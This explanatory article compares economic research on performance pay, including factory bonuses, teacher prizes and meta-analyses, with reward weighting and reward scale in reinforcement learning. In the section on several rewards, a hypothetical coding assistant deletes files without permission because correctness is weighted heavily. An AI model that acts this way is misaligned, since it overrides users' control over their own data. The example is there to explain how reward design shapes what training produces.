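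The trade-off appeared only in factories that normally paid a flat hourly wage, where the bonus raised output by 29 percent compared with the letter. In factories that already paid piece rates, the bonus raised output by less than 4 percent, and Hong and colleagues found no significant loss of quality. Perhaps these workers cared more about quality, but they also produced little extra output that could have come at the expense of quality, and they may have lowered their standards long before the inspectors arrived. The factories also did different work, so their usual pay may not explain the difference.

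### When quality holds up

Many other studies have found little or no loss of quality, and Hong and colleagues think this is often because the employer could observe quality. Hossain and List had earlier offered a bonus for quantity in one of the same factories, on tasks where managers could observe quality, and found that it did not decline. In Edward Lazear's study, workers who were paid for each car windscreen they fitted had to replace faulty ones at their own cost.

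Chetty, Saez and Sandor paid referees for the *Journal of Public Economics* to submit their reports on time, and the reports came in faster. The referees' recommendations to the editor, who knew who they were, were as good as before, but their anonymous reports to the papers' authors became slightly shorter.

In the worked example, checking quality would work much like raising b, because it gives the worker another reason to care about quality. If b rises from 1 to 1.5 while pay for output stays at 1.5, output falls from 1.33 to 1, but quality triples to 1 and the value of the work rises from 0.44 to 1. An employer may therefore gain more by inspecting the work than by changing the piece rate. However, Al-Ubaydli and colleagues found that workers on a piece rate produced better work than those on a flat wage, which the visibility of quality does not explain.

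### Prizes for exam results

Teachers can raise measured results without teaching much more. Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) studied 100 Kenyan primary schools. A Dutch charity chose 50 of them at random and offered their teachers prizes over two years. Teachers could win goods such as a suit or a tea set, worth 21 to 43 percent of a month's salary, if their school's average district exam results were among the best or most improved. The charity gave very low marks to pupils who missed an exam, so that teachers would not benefit when weak pupils dropped out.

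Schools' scores on the prize formula rose, but two-thirds of the gain came from more pupils sitting the exams. Pupils also scored higher on the exams that counted towards the prizes, especially in multiple-choice questions. On separate exams that did not affect the prizes, the gains were small and could have been due to chance. Teachers still missed about a fifth of school days. Three-quarters of the teachers interviewed said they had set more homework, but their pupils reported no difference. Schools in the programme did become more likely to offer exam practice outside normal hours, by 4.2 percentage points in the first year and 7.4 points in the second, according to *Teacher Incentives Based on Students' Test Scores in Kenya*, Innovations for Poverty Action's summary of the trial.

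The response was narrow, but Glewwe and colleagues did not find that it harmed the rest of the children's education. Scores on the other exams rose slightly, if anything, and pupils dropped out no more often. Teachers were absent so often that they could add practice sessions without taking time from ordinary lessons. Muralidharan and Sundararaman tested performance pay for teachers in India and also found no harm to unrewarded results. Some teachers do cheat, though. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina who gave her geography classes answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.

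The Chinese and Kenyan experiments each compared an incentive with no incentive. They support the model's claim that people shift effort towards the work that is paid for. They do not show that value peaks at a moderate rate and then falls, because neither compared a moderate incentive with a very large one.

### Several rewards in one training run

Developers who train language models also want several things at once. They may score each response for correctness, format, length and safety, and add up the scores:

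R = w₁·correctness + w₂·format + w₃·length + w₄·safety

Changing one reward weight relative to the others can reverse what the model learns, while multiplying all four by ten may change little because many algorithms rescale the total reward.

Suppose a coding assistant can finish a job only by deleting some files. In one response it deletes them without permission, which scores 1 for correctness and 0 for safety. In another it stops to ask, which scores 0 for correctness and 1 for safety. If correctness has a weight of 1 and safety a weight of 2, the responses score 1 and 2. The average is 1.5, so deleting has an advantage of −0.5 and asking has an advantage of 0.5. If the developer raises the weight on correctness to 3, deleting scores 3 and the average rises to 2.5. Deleting now has an advantage of 0.5 and asking has an advantage of −0.5, so training makes unauthorised deletion more likely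 even though the reward for safety has not changed.

If the task also allowed a response that finished the job without deleting anything, that response would score highest with either set of weights. The choice of weights therefore matters most when the model rarely or never produces responses that do well on everything.

### Correctness, format and length in ToolRL

*ToolRL* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) tested different reward weights while training small language models to use software tools, such as a program that looks up film times. A response earned 1 for format if it contained the required parts in the right order, and 0 otherwise. It also earned between −3 and 3 for correctness, depending on how well its choice of tool and the details it entered matched the right answer.

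The researchers tried three other weightings. The first reduced the correctness range to between −1 and 1, so that both rewards had the same maximum. The second used this smaller range for the first 30 training steps, then restored the original range and halved the format reward. The third gradually shifted the emphasis from format to correctness throughout training.

Updates depend on differences between responses' scores, so the gap between the best and worst possible scores matters more than the maximum. The second column below shows this gap, calculated from Qian and colleagues' formulas. The other columns show overall accuracy on a standard test of tool use for three models, whose names include their size in billions of parameters.

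| Weighting | Correctness range relative to format range | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 3B | Llama 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 to 1 | 46.2% | 53.0% | 44.1% |
| Equal maximums | 2 to 1 | 39.5% | 51.8% | 42.5% |
| Two stages | 2 to 1, then 12 to 1 | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.3% |
| Gradual change | 1 to 1, rising to 3 to 1 | 45.7% | 53.8% | 46.9% |

The equal maximums reduced the smallest model's performance most. Its accuracy at recognising when none of the available tools was relevant fell from 56 to 16 percent, while its accuracy on one standard set of tool calls stayed at about 78 percent. An overall score can therefore hide a large drop in one skill.

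Qian and colleagues conclude that correctness should count for more than format and that developers should change the weights gradually. The results support the first conclusion less well than they seem to. The gradual schedule produced the best score for two of the three models, yet it always gave correctness less relative weight than the original design did, and for the first two-thirds of training, less than the equal maximums did. The two-stage schedule ended with the heaviest emphasis on correctness and had the worst scores. Smooth changes may explain the gradual schedule's better results, but the researchers give only one score for each setting, and gaps of one or two points could easily be due to chance. The seven-point loss in the smallest model is less likely to be due to chance.

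The researchers also added a reward for length, worth up to 1, which grew with how much reasoning a model wrote before acting. The models generally wrote more, but overall accuracy fell from 46.2 to 33.2 percent in the smallest model and from 53.0 to 48.9 percent in the larger Qwen model. It rose by about a point in the Llama model. When the researchers raised the target length during training, the smallest model's accuracy fell further, to 28.5 percent. The length reward resembles a piece rate for something easy to count, but the experiment compared it only with no length reward and did not test different reward sizes.

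### Competition without effort

A policy does not get tired or have a limited working day, so the worker's cost of effort has no direct counterpart in training. A KL penalty does part of the same job by making it costly to move away from the reference policy. If training with such a penalty reaches its optimum, slightly raising the weight on correctness changes average safety at a rate of

Cov(correctness, safety) / β

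The covariance describes whether the more correct responses to a given prompt tend to be more or less safe. Extra weight on correctness makes the model less safe if those responses tend to be less safe, but improves both qualities if they tend to be safer. Similarly, teaching basic skills need not come at the expense of teaching children to think.

Qian and colleagues trained without a KL penalty, so any competition in their models had to have another source, most likely shared parameters. The same parameters determine which tool a model calls and whether it calls one at all, so an update that encourages calls in one situation can also encourage them where no tool fits. Training with the original reward lowered the rate at which the smallest model recognised irrelevant tools from 82 to 56 percent, though the starting rate was high partly because the model seldom produced a usable call of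 any kind. The same reward raised the 3B Qwen model's rate from 56 to 85 percent. A larger network may have more room to learn both skills, but two models are too few to establish this.

Limited training also creates a trade-off between rewards, because early updates may go mostly towards whichever is easiest to improve. Qian and colleagues saw the format score rise sharply within about 30 steps. Once every response to a prompt has the right format, they all receive the same format reward, so its weight has no effect until the model makes format mistakes again. A piece rate has a more lasting effect, because the worker can always earn more by making another item.

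## What pay experiments show when pooled

Each experiment on pay tests particular people on a particular task, usually at one or two levels of pay, so its result may not hold elsewhere. A meta-analysis puts the results of many experiments on a common scale and averages them, which reduces the influence of chance and can reveal systematic differences, such as those between laboratories and workplaces. But it cannot include comparisons that the original researchers didn't make. Most of them compared some payment for performance with none, or a stronger incentive with a weaker one, and few offered anything close to a month's income. So a positive average is good evidence that incentives usually help, but weak evidence about the effect of a very large one.

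### Correcting for missing results

Researchers may not write up disappointing results, and journals may not publish them. Researchers may also try several analyses and report only the one that gave the result they wanted. Either practice makes the published average too high, a problem called publication bias. In *Financial Incentives and Performance*, Cala, Havranek and colleagues (2022) tried to remove this bias from 1,568 estimates in 44 studies from economics journals.

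They first converted every estimate to a partial correlation:

r = t / √(t² + df)

Here t is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, and df is the degrees of freedom, roughly the number of observations. A t of 2 from about 400 observations gives a correlation of 0.1. The average correlation across all the estimates was 0.046, which is negligible under the guideline Cala and colleagues use, where the cutoff is 0.07.

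They then fitted a line relating each correlation to its standard error (SE):

r = a + b · SE

Small studies have large standard errors and need large effects to reach statistical significance. If weak results tend to go unreported, the small studies that are reported will show larger effects than the large ones, and b will be positive. The constant a is the effect the line predicts for a study with no sampling error. In the simplest version, b was 0.319 and a was 0.032. The average standard error was 0.045, so bias accounted for about 0.014 of the original 0.046.

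A straight line is a crude description, because a researcher whose result is already clearly significant has little reason to look for a larger one. Five methods that do not assume a straight line gave corrected averages between 0.013 and 0.024. Of the results within 0.05 of the usual significance threshold, 29 were significant and only 4 were not, which is direct evidence of selection.

Finally, Cala and colleagues allowed for differences between studies, such as the task and participants, and estimated the effect that would be found in an unbiased study. The estimate was −0.009 for field experiments (95 percent interval −0.080 to 0.063) and 0.07 for laboratory experiments (95 percent interval 0.01 to 0.14).

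The evidence of selective reporting is convincing, but the average was already tiny before the correction, which may be partly due to the choice of scale. Suppose a bonus raises the scores of half of 10,000 pupils by a fifth of a standard deviation. If researchers assign pupils to the bonus individually, t is about 10 and the correlation is about 0.1. If they assign whole schools, the standard error might be five times as large, because pupils in the same school tend to have similar results. Then t is 2 and, if df still counts pupils, the correlation is only 0.02, even though the bonus raised scores by the same amount.

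The formula would also give that 0.02 a very small standard error, since the standard error of a partial correlation depends mainly on df. Large trials could therefore have small correlations and small standard errors without any publication bias, and the fitted line would wrongly indicate bias. Cala and colleagues recognise that estimates and standard errors can be related for other reasons. They tried to address this by using sample size to predict the standard error, but found that sample size barely predicted it. This is odd, because the formula ties the two closely together, and it may point to a problem in the data.

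Cala and colleagues' study does not seem to have been published in a journal. In August 2026 the economics index IDEAS still listed it only as a working paper. By May, IDEAS had recorded only a few works citing the study, and none looked like a critique.

### Why other averages are larger

Most other reviews have found clear benefits. Bandiera, Fischer and colleagues (2021), in *Do Women Respond Less to Performance Pay?*, combined 17 experiments with 8,791 people. Stronger incentives raised men's output by 0.36 standard deviations, with a 95 percent interval from 0.19 to 0.53, and women responded about as much. An effect of that size would lift an average worker above about 64 percent of workers without the incentive. Garbers and Konradt (2014), in *The effect of financial incentives on performance*, found an average effect of 0.32 standard deviations across 116 studies of individual incentives.

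Psychologists have argued mainly about interesting tasks, where payment might displace enjoyment. *Pay for Performance in the Public Sector* (Weibel, Rost and Osterloh, 2010) found that incentives slightly harmed performance on these tasks, whereas a 1998 review by Jenkins, Mitra, Gupta and Shaw had found a large benefit. *Do Financial Incentives Help or Harm Performance in Interesting Tasks?* (Kim, Gerhart and Fang, 2022) estimated the difference between the two reviews' results at 0.92 standard deviations. It pooled the studies from both reviews with others and found that incentives helped about equally on interesting and uninteresting tasks.

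The table puts these results on one scale. The figures for Cala and colleagues are approximate conversions that assume two equal-sized groups of unrelated people.

| Review | What it averaged | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Cala and colleagues | All estimates, uncorrected | 0.09 |
| Cala and colleagues | Field experiments, corrected | −0.02 |
| Cala and colleagues | Laboratory experiments, corrected | 0.14 |
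| Bandiera and colleagues | Men's output | 0.36 |
| Garbers and Konradt | Individual incentives | 0.32 |
| Kim and colleagues | Interesting tasks | 0.58 |
| Kim and colleagues | Other tasks | 0.52 |
| Jenkins and colleagues, as recalculated by Kim and colleagues | Interesting tasks | 0.79 |
| Weibel and colleagues | Interesting tasks | −0.13 |

Cala and colleagues' average was far lower than those of the more favourable reviews even before correction for publication bias, so that bias cannot explain most of the gap. A more important reason is probably that the reviews cover different behaviour. Only 147 of Cala and colleagues' 1,568 estimates concern performance at work. Most of the rest concern school grades, games and charitable behaviour, and the 44 studies include research on tax compliance and disposable shopping bags. Bandiera and colleagues accepted only experiments in which individuals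 made a real effort that produced measurable output. But Cala and colleagues' work estimates average only about 0.13 standard deviations before correction, so the difference in behaviour does not explain the whole gap either.

The reviewers also counted results differently. Cala and colleagues included every usable estimate from a study, including those for subgroups, while Bandiera and colleagues took the cleanest comparison from each experiment. Cala and colleagues point out that 83 percent of the estimates in Kim's review came from laboratories, compared with 23 percent of their own. This difference would matter if pay worked better in laboratories, but Garbers and Konradt found a slightly larger effect in the field.

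The higher averages also have weaknesses. According to Cala and colleagues, none of the psychological reviews corrected for publication bias. Bandiera and colleagues describe no such correction either, and they could use only 17 of the 29 experiments that met their criteria. In an earlier version of their paper, they put the average at 0.28. Incentives probably raise output when people can produce more by trying harder, but no single estimate of the benefit deserves much confidence.

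Stronger incentives can increase output on average and still reduce it in some settings. Bandiera and colleagues estimate that the true effect varies between settings with a standard deviation of about 0.3. If the effects are normally distributed, as their model assumes, stronger incentives would reduce output in roughly one setting in nine.

### Enjoyment and quality

In separate meta-analyses, researchers have tested whether rewards make people enjoy a task less. In 1999 Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan pooled 128 experiments and found that people spent less of their free time on a task after being rewarded for it. The drop was 0.40 standard deviations when the reward was for taking part, 0.36 when it was for finishing and 0.28 when it was for doing well. Praise increased free time on the task by 0.33 standard deviations.

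In 1994, Judy Cameron and David Pierce concluded from 96 experiments that rewards did little harm overall. In a larger review in 2001, they and Katherine Banko accepted that expected, tangible rewards reduce interest in enjoyable tasks when the rewards depend only loosely on how well people do. When rewards depended on the level of performance, the three found no loss of interest and sometimes a gain. Rewards could also increase interest in dull tasks.

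The two sides therefore agreed on more than their conclusions suggest, and much of their dispute was about which experiments belonged together. Deci and his colleagues thought dull tasks were irrelevant because people have no enjoyment to lose in them, while Cameron's group thought that leaving them out made rewards look worse than they are. In *Let the evidence speak again!*, Shaw and Gupta (2015), who co-wrote the 1998 review, still called the erosion of intrinsic motivation a myth.

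Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford (2014), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance*, pooled 183 samples with 212,468 people to study performance itself. People who enjoyed a task more tended to perform better, whether or not they had an incentive, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.45. Enjoyment predicted the quality of their work better than incentives did, but incentives were better at predicting quantity.

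Enjoyment predicted performance less well when rewards depended directly on results. Cerasoli and colleagues compare this to crowding out, but the link could weaken even if people enjoyed the task just as much. If a bonus makes everyone work hard, the performance gap between people who like the task and people who don't will shrink. The correlations also don't show how much enjoyment improves performance, since people may come to enjoy what they are good at.

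Other reviews differ on how financial incentives affect the quality of work. Jenkins and colleagues found a correlation of 0.34 between incentives and quantity, but no reliable relationship with quality. Kim and colleagues found a smaller benefit for quality than for quantity, especially on interesting tasks. Garbers and Konradt found the reverse, with an effect of 0.39 on qualitative measures and 0.28 on quantitative ones. The reviewers may have classified measures differently.

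### The same incentive in different countries

Cala and colleagues found almost the same average effect in developed and developing countries. But they compared different experiments in different places, and only about 16 percent of their estimates came from developing countries. A better test gives people in several countries the same task.

Medvedev, Davenport and colleagues (2024), in *The motivating effect of monetary over psychological incentives*, asked people to judge whether photographs showed a building. Participants could stop after ten photographs and still receive a flat fee. In Britain, those who earned an extra 5 cents for every ten photographs rated 109.5 percent more photographs than those who received only the flat fee, whether or not the flat-fee group also saw a message about how much others did. In China, the increase was 19.9 percent.

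The British and Chinese participants differed in more than nationality. The British came from a website for paid online tasks and averaged 40 years old, while the Chinese came through student networks and averaged 23. But the researchers found that money also had a larger advantage in the United States than in Mexico or South Africa, where they recruited through work websites and adjusted pay for local prices. They then randomly assigned 2,065 bilingual people in India to do a study in Hindi or English. Money increased effort by 52 percent more than a psychological incentive in English, but by only 27 percent more in Hindi. Differences in wealth or internet access cannot easily explain that result.

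Medvedev and colleagues suggest that people in rich Western countries more often see work as an exchange of effort for money, while people elsewhere feel more obliged to exceed the minimum. If so, a small response to pay may partly reflect how hard people already work without it. *Monetary and Psychological Incentives Across Cultures* (Medvedev, 2024) offers some evidence beyond simple online tasks, describing an experiment in which paying students for correct answers raised test scores in the United States but not in China.

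These studies give more reason to be cautious about generalising from one Indian town to employees in London, or from American online workers to villagers in India. They concern small payments and effort, so they do not show whether people in some countries choke more easily.

### Performance at different levels of pay

Cala and colleagues report that the size of the reward makes no difference, and contrast this with Gneezy and Rustichini's advice to pay enough or not at all. But the 44 studies they pooled are poorly suited to testing that advice or choking, because they include neither Gneezy and Rustichini's experiments nor those of Ariely and colleagues on very large bonuses.

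They measure a reward's size as the logarithm of the average payoff divided by the logarithm of median monthly spending in the country. Where people typically spend $1,000 a month, the average score of 0.6 corresponds to about $63. In one comparison, they count a reward as large if it scores at least 0.5, which is only about $32 in the same country. The measure also gives different scores to rewards worth the same share of monthly spending. A tenth of a month's spending scores 0.67 where people spend $1,000 a month, but 0.5 where they spend $100.

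The analysis also tests for a steady rise or fall in performance as rewards grow. If performance first improved and then declined, the rise and the decline could cancel out and leave a flat line. Kim and colleagues found that incentives helped at different intensities, but an average benefit at each intensity would not rule out a decline at the extreme.

Experiments that randomly assign several levels of pay are more informative. In DellaVigna and Pope's key-pressing task, more than half of the gain came from the smallest piece rate, and a rate 100 times higher added only another 16 percent. A hundredfold increase in the bonus barely changed accuracy in Nairobi but coincided with much worse play in rural India. For simple work, performance seems to rise quickly with the first payment and then level off. For difficult tasks, the effect of very high pay seems to depend on the task and the people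 doing it, and too few experiments have tested pay that high to show where performance would start to decline.

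## Multiplying all rewards by a constant in reinforcement learning

Very high pay is expensive to test, but in reinforcement learning a designer can make every reward a thousand times larger by changing the reward scale, a single number that multiplies all the rewards in a training run. In the simplest theory, the reward scale doesn't change which policy is best, but in practice it can determine whether a program learns anything.

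### Why the best policy stays the same

Let J(π) be the expected return of a policy π:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at each step, and γ is the discount, a number between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count for less. Multiplying every reward by a positive constant c multiplies the sum by c, so each policy's expected return changes from J(π) to c·J(π). The best policy π* satisfies J(π*) ≥ J(π) for every policy π, so c·J(π*) ≥ c·J(π), and π* is still the best.

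Adding a constant to every reward is also harmless if all episodes last equally long, because every policy then gains the same amount. It can change the best policy when actions affect how long an episode lasts. Suppose a robot earns 10 for leaving a maze and can either leave after 5 steps or wander until the 50-step limit. Without discounting, leaving is worth 10 and wandering is worth nothing. If the designer adds 1 to the reward at every step, leaving is worth 15 and wandering is worth 50.

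Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, tested both scaling rewards and adding a constant to them. They trained a network to control a search algorithm by choosing how many candidate solutions to test at each step. The reward was the improvement in the best solution minus the number of tests, and an episode normally ended when the search found the optimum. On the second-largest problem in their main experiments, dividing every reward by the problem size of 200 reduced the average number of tests the best trained policies needed from 1,409 to 1,364. Subtracting 5 from every reward reduced it to 1,134, while adding 5 increased it to 1,578.

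Nguyen and colleagues say the subtraction encourages exploration by making untried actions look better than ones the network has tried. The policies did vary more during training, which supports this. But the subtraction may also have helped by changing the goal. Episodes had no fixed length, so subtracting 5 penalised every extra step and favoured testing more candidates at once to finish in fewer steps. Before the change, training had tended to get stuck on policies that tested as few as possible.

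### How a constant can still change training

The proof compares finished policies, not how training reaches them. In plain gradient descent, a larger reward scale makes every policy update larger, just as a higher learning rate would. Very small updates slow learning, and very large ones can overshoot a good policy and leave the network worse than before.

Many algorithms also train a value function, usually by minimising half the squared difference between its prediction and the return. Suppose it predicts 1.5 and the return is 2. The error is 0.5 and the loss is 0.125. If rewards and predictions are both ten times larger, the error is 5 and the loss is 12.5, 100 times as large. The policy loss is proportional to the advantage, so it grows only tenfold.

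van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, showed how this affects different layers of a network. To predict returns twice as large, the weights in the last layer have to double. The updates to earlier layers depend on those weights multiplied by the error, which has also doubled. Doubling the returns therefore quadruples the updates to the earlier layers, although those layers have no need to change faster.

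Gradient clipping can make this imbalance worse. When the gradient is longer than a set limit, clipping shrinks all of its parts by the same factor. Suppose the limit is 0.5, the policy's part of the gradient has length 0.3, and the value function's part has length 0.4. If the two parts are at right angles, their combined length is 0.5, so clipping changes nothing. Now suppose rewards become ten times larger, which increases the policy's part tenfold to 3 and the value function's part a hundredfold to 40. Their combined length is about 40.1, so clipping shrinks the policy's part to about 0.04, roughly an eighth of its length before the rewards grew.

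Large updates can also disable parts of the network. Some units have outputs with fixed upper and lower limits. A unit near either limit is called saturated, and it learns very slowly because changes in its input barely affect its output, so almost no gradient passes through it. Rectified linear units (ReLUs) output zero for any negative input. If an update makes a ReLU's input negative in every situation, the unit is "dead", meaning that it outputs only zero and receives no gradient that could revive it directly.

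### What the Adam optimiser cancels

Adam, a popular replacement for plain gradient descent, removes some of these effects. For each parameter it keeps a running average of the gradient, m, and of the squared gradient, v. It then changes the parameter by

α · m / (√v + ε)

where α is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Multiplying the gradient by c multiplies both m and √v by c, so c cancels unless √v is so small that ε matters. With a steady gradient of 0.01 and an ε of 0.001, the fraction is 0.91. Making the gradient 1,000 times larger raises it only to 1.00, but making it 1,000 times smaller reduces it to 0.01. Adam therefore copes better with rewards that are too large than with rewards that are too small. Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021), in *Return-based Scaling*, observed the same asymmetry in agents that were learning Atari video games.

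Adam only partly cancels the effect of reward scale. Its steps are about the same size at any scale, so a value function that starts near zero needs many more steps to predict returns of 1,000 than returns of 1. If the policy and value function share parameters, Adam rescales their combined gradient but does not correct the imbalance between the two gradients. A larger reward scale can also weaken the influence of loss terms that do not grow with reward.

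*Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (2025) reports that multiplying the policy loss by 0.05 was important for stable training in simulated experiments. The researchers note that this differs from lowering the learning rate because weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero, responds differently to the two changes. They did not tune the constant carefully. They expected returns between about −20 and 20, so they chose 0.05 to keep the weight on each update roughly between −1 and 1.

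It can be hard to identify why changing the rewards alters performance. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) trained agents to protect a simulated network of ten computers, with a reward of 1 for each step when no computer was compromised. Every episode lasted 100 steps, so adding a constant to each reward could not change the best policy. It still changed performance, and the researchers attributed this to the gradient clipping that the policy and value function shared. After they gave the policy and value function separate networks and separate clipping, and retuned other settings, adding 0.5 to each reward or subtracting up to 1.5 made little difference in most tests. In the hardest test, though, the average number of compromised computers rose from 2.7 with no change to 5.0 with the largest subtraction.

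Shared clipping is a plausible explanation, but it does not fit another of their results well. In an earlier test, apparently with the standard program, subtracting 1 from every reward did no clear harm, and in one setting it raised the number of runs that found the best policy from 10 to 20 out of 25. The standard program also uses the Adam optimizer, which would largely undo the effect of clipping if it shrank the policy's gradient by a constant factor. Retuning may therefore account for some of the later improvement.

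### Experiments with reward scale

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) drew wide attention to reward scale as a reason researchers struggled to reproduce each other's results. Several earlier studies had multiplied rewards by 0.1 when using DDPG, an algorithm for continuous movements such as those of a robot's joints. Henderson and colleagues found that the scale could have a large effect, but no value was consistently best. In one example, DDPG failed to learn on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, when the scale was below 0.01. The effect also changed when they added layer normalisation, which standardises the signals inside the network. This suggests the cause lay in how the network learned, since the task was the same.

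"Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters" reports only five runs per setting, so small differences between settings are weak evidence. The paper also describes ten runs of a different algorithm with identical settings. When these were split into two groups of five, the difference between the groups was statistically significant. A complete failure to learn is therefore stronger evidence that reward scale matters than a modest change in the average score.

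Wu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *ANS*, found that larger rewards often worked better in networks of ReLUs, although many researchers had assumed that smaller ones were safer. They tested DDPG and another algorithm, A2C, on simulated robots. With a reward scale of 0.5, A2C failed to find a good way for one robot to walk, while larger scales succeeded. Wu and colleagues suggest that a scale of 5 or 10 usually does no harm, but they found that very large scales could prevent learning from converging.

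After multiplying the rewards by c, they divided the value function's estimates by c before using them to update the policy. This kept the policy's updates the same size, so any difference had to start in the value function. Smaller rewards tended to leave more units apparently dead, whereas lower learning rates left fewer. Wu and colleagues explain that when the returns shrink, training has to lower the network's outputs, which can push some units permanently below zero.

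Dead units are probably not the whole explanation. Wu and colleagues also tried leaky ReLUs, which pass a weak signal for negative inputs and so cannot die in this way. Reward scale still mattered a lot, and these networks generally performed worse than those with ordinary ReLUs.

Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, tested a much wider range in Catch, a simple game in which a player moves a paddle to meet a falling ball. Luo compared A2C, A2C with a normalisation method called PopArt, and Disco103, an update rule found by a computer search. Disco103 has a memory that carries information from one update to the next, and Luo also tested it with this memory repeatedly erased. The table gives typical scores from 12 runs, where 0 is random play and 1 is perfect play.

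| Reward scale | A2C | A2C with PopArt | Disco103 | Disco103 without memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.828 | 0.004 |
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.975 | 0.994 | 0.991 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.995 |

Ordinary A2C played almost perfectly with the original rewards, but randomly when they were multiplied or divided by 1,000. This effect is much larger than in most of the experiments on pay, but it depends on the algorithm. Disco103's scores fell only slightly with rewards 1,000 times larger or smaller, although they varied a lot between runs at the smallest scale. Its memory seems to have helped it adjust to very small rewards.

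The effect also depends on the task. In a small version of the Atari game Breakout, A2C kept 77 percent of its usual performance when rewards were 100 times smaller and 92 percent when they were 100 times larger. In Freeway, it kept 0.3 percent with the smaller rewards and 70 percent with the larger ones. A reward scale that works in one game may therefore not work in another, even with the same algorithm.

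### When scale changes the best policy itself

Reward scale matters even in theory when training also maximises something that does not grow with reward. The KL penalty is the main example in language models. For a single prompt, let r(y) be the reward for response y and π_ref(y) its probability under the reference policy. Training then maximises

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the policy's own responses. The best policy is

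π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To prove this, rearrange the formula to get r(y) = β·log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β·log Z. Substituting this into the quantity that training maximises gives

β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π and π* are identical, so π* is the best policy.

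Multiplying every reward by c changes exp(r/β) to exp(cr/β), which is the same as dividing β by c. Suppose the reference policy gives three responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their rewards are 1, 2 and 3, and β is 1. The best policy then changes with the reward scale like this:

| Reward scale | Equivalent β at the original scale | First response | Second response | Third response | Average original reward |
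|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No finite value | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.70 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 1.76 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 2.35 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 2.99 |

With the original rewards, the best policy gives the first two responses together nearly half the probability. With rewards five times larger, it almost always chooses the third. Adding the same constant to all three rewards would not change the best policy, because it would multiply every term by the same factor, which cancels when we divide by Z.

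Judging how strongly a developer has restrained a model therefore requires knowing the reward scale as well as β. Doubling the spread of a reward model's scores halves the effective penalty, so training pushes the model being trained harder toward high scores. This can reduce true quality if the scores are imperfect.

An entropy bonus works the same way. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability among actions, and rewarding it favors policies that keep trying different actions. With a fixed number of possible actions, an entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty whose reference policy chooses every action equally often. Its coefficient, often called the temperature, plays the role of β. In tasks with several steps, the expected future return from an action, including future entropy bonuses, replaces its immediate reward.

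*Soft Actor-Critic* (2018) introduced an algorithm with an entropy bonus. It fixed the bonus's weight, called the temperature, at 1 and adjusted the reward scale instead. On a simulated four-legged robot, small rewards left the policy choosing actions almost at random. With large rewards, the policy improved quickly at first but soon stopped trying alternatives and settled on a poor way of moving. A scale in between worked best. The paper used a scale of 5 for four simulated robots, including this one, and 10 and 20 for two versions of a humanoid.

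This is probably the closest reward scale comes to the rise and fall in performance that some psychologists expect in people. But the large rewards hurt performance by reducing exploration during training, not by disrupting a skill the policy already had. An entropy bonus may also explain some of A2C's failures with tiny rewards, since A2C implementations often include one and it could easily outweigh rewards that small.

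A later version of the algorithm, in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018), adjusts the temperature automatically to reach a target entropy. If rewards become ten times larger, a temperature ten times higher gives the same policy, so in principle the adjustment cancels the effect of the reward scale. The designer has to choose the target entropy instead, but it does not depend on the units of reward.

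### Clipping, rescaling and compressing rewards

The simplest remedy is to clip each reward to between −1 and 1. DQN, an early program that learned many Atari games, did this so that the same settings would work for every game. But clipping can change the best policy, because it does not shrink all rewards equally. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, a pellet is worth 10 points and a ghost up to 1,600, but clipping reduces both rewards to 1, so eating two pellets counts for more than eating a ghost.

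Clipping still works well in many Atari games, where collecting rewards frequently is usually a good way to score highly. Schaul and colleagues compared scaling methods in an otherwise standard agent and found that clipping gave the highest average score. They also point out that it makes some games, such as *Bowling* and *Skiing*, impossible to solve.

Van Hasselt and colleagues designed PopArt to avoid this distortion. It keeps running estimates of the average return, μ, and its standard deviation, σ, and trains the network to predict (return − μ)/σ. Multiplying the network's output by σ and adding μ gives the prediction in the original units. Updating μ and σ would normally change every prediction, including the accurate ones, so PopArt also adjusts the last layer to keep the predictions unchanged. Suppose the output is 3 when μ is 0 and σ is 1, so the prediction is 3. If μ then changes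 to 5 and σ to 10, PopArt changes the output to −0.2, which keeps the prediction at 10 × (−0.2) + 5 = 3.

PopArt updates its running estimates before learning from a new return, which limits the effect of an unexpectedly large one. If each new return has a weight of 0.0001 in those estimates, the normalised value stays between −100 and 100, however large the return is. Van Hasselt and colleagues report that PopArt let them stop clipping rewards in Atari without reducing overall performance.

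In Luo's experiment, PopArt fixed the problem with large rewards but not the one with small rewards. One possible reason is that programmers usually set a minimum for σ to avoid numerical problems. When the true spread of returns is below this minimum, PopArt cannot fully correct for it. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) set the minimum at 0.0001, and Schaul and colleagues set it at 0.001.

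Schaul and colleagues proposed a simpler method, return-based scaling, which divides the value function's errors by a number σ calculated from

σ² = Var(R) + Var(γ) · E[G²]

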